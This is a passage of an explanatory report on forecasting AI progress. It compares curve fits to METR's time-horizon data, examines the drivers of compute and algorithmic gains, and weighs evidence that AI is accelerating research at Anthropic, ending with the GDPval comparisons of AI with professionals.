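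Software alone does not explain the difference, since computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of just −0.29. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks changed the METR slope only to −0.99. Mertens and colleagues also considered whether errors in the reported task times had flattened their curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to close the gap, which they find implausible.

The most likely explanation is that the two studies use different kinds of tasks. METR's long tasks require many steps that depend on one another, and a mistake in any of them can make a test fail. In the MIT study, a model writes one text of at most 700 words and can't open files or run programs. For a task that takes a person 20 hours, an experienced reader may find such a text acceptable without being able to check whether it would work in practice. The flat curve is therefore good evidence about written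 answers to workplace problems, but weaker evidence about whole projects.

The study also reports that the length of task that frontier models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than most of METR's estimates. But the success rate rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Both figures are correct because the curve of success rate against task length is so flat that raising the success rate from 60% to 62% doubles the task length. With METR's typical slope of 0.6 for a single model, the rate would have to rise from 60% to 73%.

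Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates. Their estimate of the doubling time fell from 3.8 months in the preliminary version of the study, which had about 17,000 ratings, to 2.7 months in the full sample, while the estimated annual gain in success rates hardly changed.

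## Which curve fits the data

Forecasting from METR's time horizons requires choosing a curve that continues beyond the latest model. Researchers have fitted very different curves to nearly the same data. One levels off at about four hours, while another reaches infinity within a few years.

### Why early data can't reveal an S-curve

Suppose the time horizon starts at one minute and at first doubles with each generation of models. The table compares exponential growth with two S-curves, one with a ceiling of 10,000 minutes (about a month of working time) and one with a ceiling of 1,000 minutes (about two working days).

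| Generation | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

After eight generations, the lower S-curve is 20% below the exponential. This gap is too small to detect, because METR's error bars for a single model have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for recent models. The gap reaches a factor of two at around generation ten, the lower curve's inflection point.

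Every logistic curve starts out close to an exponential. At its inflection point, the logistic curve is at half its ceiling, while the exponential has reached the full ceiling. Before then, the gap between them is therefore no larger than an ordinary measurement error, though several models in a row falling below the exponential would give a somewhat earlier warning of a slowdown.

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. Small changes in early data can produce wildly different ceilings, as they do for the curves above, and growth in the time horizon has shown no sign of slowing. The lack of slowing is evidence against a low ceiling, but a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling would show no sign of slowing yet either.

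### What the data rule out

Linear growth does not fit the data over the full period. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon at two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 and about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. A straight line between those two points would give GPT-4 a horizon of about 73 minutes, but METR measured about five. Kwa and colleagues also found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

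A single exponential fits the data well but not perfectly. The result for o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Two exponentials with a break in 2024 could account for this, and METR's shorter doubling times for recent models also support such a break.

The uneven difficulty of METR's tasks doesn't explain the break. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so models needed little improvement to cross that range. Yet on the original tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months from GPT-4 to o1, roughly when models were crossing that range, and about every four months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5. Correcting for the similar difficulty of those tasks would make the acceleration look sharper.

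In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss compared four curves on the newer task suite, using a method that estimates the trend and the difficulty of the tasks together. The curves were an exponential with a doubling time of 4.3 months, a quadratic that allowed growth to accelerate, a power law that allowed it to accelerate or slow, and a saturating curve that put a ceiling on ability. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

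| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

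The exponential and quadratic curves predict dates ten months apart for a one-month horizon and more than two and a half years apart for a 125-year horizon. The 95% intervals in brackets account for uncertainty within each curve but not for the possibility that the curve is wrong. Moss acknowledges that they are also too narrow, because the method treats the human completion times as exact.

Kwa replied that including models back to 2019 would probably favour the exponential or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss then added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. The longer record had a visible kink near o1, which none of the smooth curves fitted well.

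### An S-curve with its inflection in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR dismissed the S-curve too quickly. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, used METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

h(d) = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂),

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. The constants δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint came out. METR had reported that its own S-curve fit put the inflection far in the future.

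Since σ equals one half at the inflection point on 6 June, the ceiling is twice the curve's value on that date. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 92 minutes seven weeks earlier, and GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes nine weeks later. The curve typically misses its data points by only about five minutes, so its value on 6 June should be roughly 110 minutes. That implies a ceiling of about 220 minutes, a little under four hours.

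Claude Opus 4.5, which the analysis doesn't include, had already exceeded this ceiling, with a time horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks, but the confidence interval is too wide for this result alone to refute it. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, the model succeeded on about half the tasks lasting 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those lasting 2 to 4 hours, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on a few tasks.

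Later models exceeded the ceiling by far more. METR's revised task suite raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts the ceiling at just under six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview had one of at least 16 hours that spring. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at five hours, so its true horizon could be below the adjusted ceiling, but the two results together make a ceiling that low very unlikely.

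### Why the S-curve fitted so well

Ge and colleagues compared five fitted curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between a curve and METR's horizons. Its square root gives the size of a typical miss in minutes.

| Fit | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning ability, both S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
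| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning ability, both splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning ability, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has a much lower error than the others, but it is also the only curve that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising this error. METR fits its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, and the three two-component curves are fitted by maximising the likelihood of the models' successes and failures on individual tasks. Ge and colleagues concede that this makes the comparison unfair.

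Measuring squared errors in minutes also gives the longest horizons far more weight. If a curve misses a 160-minute horizon by 10%, the squared error is 256. If it gives GPT-2 a horizon of one minute instead of two seconds, it is wrong by a factor of 30, but the squared error is less than 1. The first six years of data therefore have almost no effect on the fit compared with the last few models.

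With base-2 logarithms, a 10% miss has a squared error of about 0.02, and a miss by a factor of 30 has one of about 24. Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in a time horizon is roughly proportional to its length. They also give the early models weight in the fit, which is necessary for judging a trend that starts in 2019.

A typical error of five minutes is suspiciously small for such noisy data. METR's interval for GPT-5 on the revised tasks is about two to eight hours. A curve that passes within minutes of every estimate is probably fitting some of the noise, and Ge and colleagues had too few models to set some aside and test the curve's predictions on them.

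### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Their other proposal explains why growth might look exponential for years and then stop. They treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying model can do:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)).

Here b is base ability, r is reasoning ability (zero for models without reasoning), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. If a base model could handle 30-minute tasks and reasoning made the bracketed term equal to 4, the combined horizon would be two hours.

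Fitting S-curves to both components puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026, four months after the preprint. In this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth, reasoning took over as those gains faded, and the horizon will level off unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

A theorem in the paper supports the general idea. It takes k S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points and multiplies them:

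f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2.

Before time zero, the product grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kx). From time zero until the last inflection, it roughly follows exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²). After that, it stays between 25% and 100% of its ceiling.

The product of three well-separated curves starts with a growth rate of about 3. Each curve contributes half its initial rate at its own inflection and then fades out, so the total falls to about 2.5 at the first inflection, 1.5 at the second and 0.5 at the third. The product therefore bends only downwards on a logarithmic axis, so it can't explain METR's data, which bent upwards in 2024.

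The fitted formula can describe the acceleration that the researchers wanted to explain, because of the 1 in the bracket. When reasoning first appears, the bracket is close to 1 and base ability is growing as before. As reasoning improves, the bracket adds to that growth. The theorem shows that a series of S-curves can look exponential for a while, but it doesn't describe the acceleration.

Ge and colleagues expected their two-part model and METR's exponential to give similar forecasts until about July 2026 and then diverge. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute time horizon gives only about five hours by that July. Mythos Preview's result that spring was at least three times as long, so both forecasts were probably too low even before they diverged.

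METR had added no newer model to its tracker by that summer, so its chart can't show whether growth slowed after June. The ECI is an indirect check, because a five-point gain corresponds roughly to one doubling of the horizon. The index rose by about 16 points a year up to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is evidence against an early plateau, although three months is a short time to see one.

The June 2025 inflection and the four-hour ceiling have not held up, but Ge and colleagues presented their curves as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. Their broader argument still holds, because a good fit to past horizons doesn't rule out a later levelling-off. If growth has come from a series of technologies, its continuation depends on whether another one arrives, and a curve fitted to release dates can't predict that.

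### Faster than exponential

One of the forecasting models accompanying *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario of AI's rapid rise, gave substantial weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The model extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to outperform the best programmers at an AI company.

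Such growth has a surprising consequence. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. The doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, which add up to

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The horizon doubles infinitely many times in those 40 months, so it becomes infinite at the end. With a constant doubling time of four months, it would have doubled only ten times.

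The starting horizon also matters much less if each doubling takes less time than the last. Reaching 1,000 hours takes about ten doublings from a horizon of one hour and about 16 from one minute. Starting from one minute instead of one hour delays the date by two years if every doubling takes four months, but by only six or seven months if the doubling times shrink.

Kwa and colleagues note that a true AGI could complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon might be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. They also expect that training models specifically as agents, and eventually automating AI research, are more likely to speed up the trend than slow it. Neither argument shows when the doubling times would start to shrink, or by how much.

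The best-known criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025). titotal argued at length that the accelerating curve lacked justification, and also objected that the current time horizon had almost no effect on the forecast. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, disagreed at first because its median dates ranged from 2027 to 2035 depending on the starting horizon. He later accepted that the model behaved unreasonably when that horizon was very low.

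titotal also offered "six stories that fit the data", to show that the past record was compatible with very different futures. Lifland released an updated model just before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a largely sympathetic response to the critique, mentions that its author had tried the simulation and set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero because the assumption looked suspicious.

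The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* disagreed with most of the criticisms but conceded that the original model had important limitations and a few errors. Under Lifland's assumptions, correcting the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters defended the exercise, arguing that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

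A 27-month correction is large for a forecast that originally looked only 28 months ahead. Neither the reply nor the critique shows that accelerating growth is impossible. Moss tried fitting a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but METR's data barely changed the date Moss had initially assumed, so anyone who uses such a curve is choosing the date themselves.

METR's doubling time has shortened since 2019, which is some evidence of acceleration, but a single break in 2024 would also produce that result. The ECI fits a single break better, because its growth sped up around April 2024 and then stayed roughly steady for more than two years. If each doubling had kept getting shorter, the index should have kept speeding up.

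### The seven-month trend against later results

Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing the predictions of influential models with what happens later. METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, a month after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so results from later AI models can test it. The table projects forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute time horizon at two doubling times. It also includes a straight line through the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. All times are in hours.

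| Model | Months later | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Straight line | Measured (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 | About 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 | About 12 (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 14 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 7.7 | At least 16 |

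The seven-month trend was too slow. Every model exceeded its predictions, which are at or below the lower end of every available interval. The four-month trend's predictions fall within all of these intervals. They are also consistently low, but all the models attempted the same tasks, so their errors are likely to go in the same direction.

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon stays above the 3.3 hours predicted by the seven-month trend under other ways of analysing the data. In tests for METR, Barry found that fitting other reasonable curves to the success rate lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which would leave Opus 4.6 at about eight hours. Barry couldn't rule out a reduction of up to 60% for errors in task length, but even that would leave almost five hours.

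The starting point is also uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and a seven-month doubling from 106 minutes would reach 5.8 hours after a year, inside the interval for Opus 4.6. But because errors tend to be shared across models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true value is unlikely to be at the high end of its interval while Opus 4.6's is at the low end.

The main caveat is that METR revised the tasks during the test. The seven-month doubling time came from the original suite, while the results above come from the larger suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), on which the same models show faster growth. On the original tasks, the horizon rose from 92 minutes for o3 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in seven months. The seven-month trend predicts about 184 minutes, which is well inside the interval for Opus 4.5, so results on the original tasks alone don't reject the trend.

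The faster rate is also hard to distinguish from linear growth over so short a period. The straight line passes close to o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and falls within the interval for Opus 4.6. Ge and colleagues also observed that progress since late 2024 looked linear when plotted in hours. Only Mythos Preview clearly exceeds the line, and its horizon is at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

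## What drives the trend

The causes of AI's past growth give some clues about how long it will last, which a curve fitted to past results can't show. If AI improves because companies keep multiplying the computing power and money they put in, progress will slow when those inputs stop multiplying. If AI speeds up the research, progress could continue or accelerate without faster growth in the other inputs.

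### Why steady gains need multiplying inputs

Scaling laws describe how much more accurately language models predict text when companies train them with more computing power, or compute. Some error always remains, because nobody can know exactly what a person will write next. In a simple scaling law, the rest of the error, called reducible error, falls as a power of compute:

reducible error = k · C^(−0.05).

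Here C is training compute and k is a constant. The exponent depends on the models and the error measure, but −0.05 illustrates how slowly the error can fall.

| Training compute | Reducible error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 89 |
| 100 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 71 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining reducible error. If compute quadruples every year, this error falls by about 7% a year and halves in ten years. If companies instead add one unit of compute each year, going from one unit to two cuts the error by 3.4%, but going from ten to eleven cuts it by only 0.5%. Steady progress under this scaling law therefore requires compute to grow exponentially.

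Amodei cites scaling laws as predicting an exponential increase in capability, but the laws describe falling prediction error, with diminishing returns to scale. A small drop in error can still raise test scores a lot.

### Compute, money and efficiency

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that compute historically grew three- to fourfold a year. Time horizons grew at about the same rate before 2024. Spending has grown more slowly than compute because newer chips do more calculations per dollar. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 trillion in eight years.

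Better algorithms let companies get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 to 4 times | 6 to 8 months |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 2.4 times | 9.5 months |
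| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) | 8 months (5 to 14) |

Over five years, training would become about 20 times as efficient at the slow end of the range for efficiency gains, and about 4,000 times as efficient at the fast end.

Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by efficiency, has grown roughly eight- to elevenfold a year at the central estimate. If each tenfold increase adds 7 to 11 ECI points, as in two of the Llama families that Ho and colleagues studied, the index should rise by about 6 to 12 points a year. It rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. This calculation is rough because it relies on a few Llama models, but it suggests that the usual growth in inputs can explain the earlier pace and not the later one.

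Compute can't keep growing this fast forever. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) identified electrical power and the supply of chips as the tightest limits. AI processors need specialized fast memory, and factories can expand its production only gradually. Epoch AI still considered a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's feasible by 2030. That would mean growth of about 3.7-fold a year from 2023, close to the historical rate. After 2030, according to *METR Time Horizons*, sustaining this growth would cost trillions of dollars. If AGI has not arrived by then, growth in compute would slow sharply, and so would AI progress.

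### A boost that may be temporary

The main change in 2024 was in how companies used compute. They began to use much more of it for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The resulting reasoning models also use more compute per question because they work through intermediate steps. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four, including the ECI and METR's 50% time horizon, showed strong evidence of an acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

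The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow unusually fast at first because it started small. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for ordinary training and one unit for reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning compute tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Another tenfold increase raises the total by 82%, and a third makes it 5.5 times as large. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the whole compute budget.

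*METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027. It estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.5 months. It calculates that two years of this growth would make horizons about ten times as long as doubling every seven months would have, which is equivalent to two extra years of progress at the slower rate. If growth then returned to the slower rate, horizons would keep that lead, but forecasts that extended the faster rate would be too high by a growing margin.

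The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most of the recent gains came from using more compute to answer each question. *METR Time Horizons* notes that if he is right, progress should soon return to its earlier pace. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for longer reasoning on every question. If AI completes a task for $5 and a person charges $100, the company can increase the compute twentyfold before the AI costs as much as the person. If each further gain takes ten times as much compute, the second gain will make the AI more expensive than the person.

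There was little sign of the slowdown by autumn 2026. The ECI was still rising at about 16 points a year in September. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* saw signs of slower growth in the 80% horizons after o3, but those horizons depend heavily on the shape of METR's fitted curve. It's also possible that the boost from reinforcement learning did fade and something else replaced it.

### METR's study of Anthropic

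AI's help with AI research is the obvious candidate, and METR investigated it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the material METR's team could see included test scores for unreleased models, records of compute and efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and code output. The team also interviewed about 15 key employees. NDTV reports in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

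METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, it now rises by 19, but this doesn't mean the models are 1.9 times as capable as they were.

Three of the models in the data are unreleased, and the Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Including them affects the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier estimate without them, in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Outsiders who track only public models would have seen less of the acceleration, and seen it later.

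Based on everything their team had seen, most of the METR staff on the project also concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers can't check most of the evidence for that judgment. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the public has to rely on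 METR's account, and METR itself says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Is Anthropic's acceleration real?

Anthropic had been more cautious. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

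The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold in its safety policy. Crossing it requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. A company that reports "less than two" when its best estimate is 1.97 is technically correct, but readers will imagine a larger difference. Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, reports that Anthropic, in the latest filing for its stock market listing, says it has now crossed the threshold, based on recent progress and what it expects from its next models.

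METR's estimate depends on the method used to analyse the test scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different methods gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4.

One explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic was catching up. Suppose the best models in the industry improve by 15 points a year and a company starts eight points behind. If it catches up within a year, its models improve by 23 points, about 1.5 times the industry's rate. After that, its rate should fall back to 15. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. It also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined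 public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

Ord raises a different objection, that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. If the index rose by 19 points in a year instead of ten, and five of those points came from such a jump, the underlying rate would be 14 points a year. Ord reads the scores as showing an acceleration by a factor of about 1.4. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise warned that a jump in one model's results might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that companies couldn't sustain.

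The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of the evidence Anthropic had left in, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He is right about METR's reasoning, but his reply can't settle the question for anyone who hasn't seen the rest of the evidence.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's private August report, one indicator, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
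| Claude Opus 5.5 documentation, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 documentation | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for a one-off jump | About 1.4 |

All of these estimates are above one, so some acceleration at Anthropic is likely. A doubling is much less certain, and the public ECI showed no clear second acceleration for the industry by September 2026. The AECI also consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so messier work may not have sped up as much. But Rodriguez notes that AI's mathematics scores have hardly accelerated even as models solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so the index may also miss some progress.

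### How much of it comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. On a simple reading, this means that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

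There is little published evidence for the 80% figure. Progress sped up at around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, which is consistent with the figure. Researchers also told METR that they could try many more ideas. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the number.

Polls of Anthropic staff gave a much higher figure. In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

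METR's own survey that month also suggests caution about reports of speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

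A very large uplift may nevertheless be necessary if AI did double the pace. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report. Effective compute, she argues, grows through both more training compute and better algorithms. If each contributes half an order of magnitude a year, the total is one. Doubling that total to two while training compute still contributes half requires 1.5 from algorithms, three times as much as before.

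Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, a simple model of algorithmic progress is

progress = √(labour × experiment compute).

With experiment compute unchanged, tripling the pace of progress requires nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would need to be two to three times faster, which would require four to nine times the labour. She raises this to roughly ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The Slack polls' 12-fold uplift is close to this, but the polls are such weak evidence that the match adds little support.

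The required uplift is much smaller if experiment compute also grew faster. In the same formula, three times the labour and three times the experiment compute also triple progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do exactly this, because faster researchers need more compute to test their ideas. He uses a similar formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

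progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and research compute makes it four times as fast. Once Tadepalli counts the growth in research compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can use more compute for experiments without changing how it trains its final models.

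Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then AI indirectly caused the growth in compute too. The distinction still matters in practice, because an acceleration that needs ever more experiment compute is easier to limit. Tadepalli argues that his result favours rules restricting that compute.

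### Whether the feedback sustains itself

If AI speeds up research, and the research produces better AI, each generation could take less time to develop than the last. This depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months, and each later doubling requires twice as much research as the one before. Suppose also that the better AI from each doubling multiplies the research done per month. The table gives the length of each doubling in months.

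| Research per month after each doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 | 16 | 21 | 28 |
| 2 times as much | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 times as much | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

AI helps with research in all three cases, but progress accelerates only in the last. A single large uplift isn't enough either. If AI suddenly made researchers ten times as fast and then stopped improving, the next doublings would come quickly, but each would still take longer than the one before. Cotra similarly argues that because Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly the old rate, the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the faster pace.

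A shortage of compute would make sustained acceleration harder. Under the square-root formula, if each improvement in AI quadruples labour but experiment compute stays the same, research output only doubles. That would move a company from rapid acceleration to the middle row of the table.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Employees told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and made few contributions on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change.

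Many researchers did not expect AI to matter this much so soon. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted only a 1.15x to 1.3x speed-up for 2026. *METR Time Horizons* had suggested that AI might roughly double the pace of research at AI companies once models reached six-month time horizons, perhaps in early 2028. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, something close to that happened more than a year earlier. But one year of faster progress could come from either a feedback loop that keeps accelerating or a one-time uplift whose effect will fade.

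## Experiments comparing people and AI at work

Polls like Anthropic's depend on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. Experiments can check those estimates by giving the same work to people and to AI, or to people with and without AI.

### Blind comparisons with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on the kind of work people do for a living. It covers 44 computer-based occupations, including lawyers, accountants and nurses, chosen because they had the largest total wages within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product.

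For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by the human and the AI. People need almost seven hours on average for one of these tasks, and graders took over an hour for each comparison. The blinding was imperfect, since xAI's model Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Judgments of quality were also partly subjective, and pairs of graders agreed only 71% of the time.

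| Model | Win rate against professionals | Speed compared with a person | Speed after review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the win rates of OpenAI's models rose roughly linearly over time. They rose by about 1.8 percentage points a month from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, so OpenAI's test at least didn't favour its own models. In a later conference poster on *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues report that the top model won or tied roughly 74% of comparisons, well above the 50% that would mean parity.

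A win rate measures how often graders prefer the AI's product, but not by how much. A model that wins 74% of comparisons narrowly could be less useful than one that wins 60% and never makes a serious mistake. When other graders reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its losing products bad or worse, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis. They most often rated the losing product acceptable but weaker than the human's.

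The last column of the table allows for checking. Suppose a professional asks a model for a product, reviews it, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) · H,

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the win rate and H is the time a person needs for the task. The averages for H and R were 404 and 109 minutes, and GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the total comes to 360 minutes, so a model that works 90 times as fast as a person saves the professional about 11% of the time. GPT-4o would have cost the professional an extra hour.

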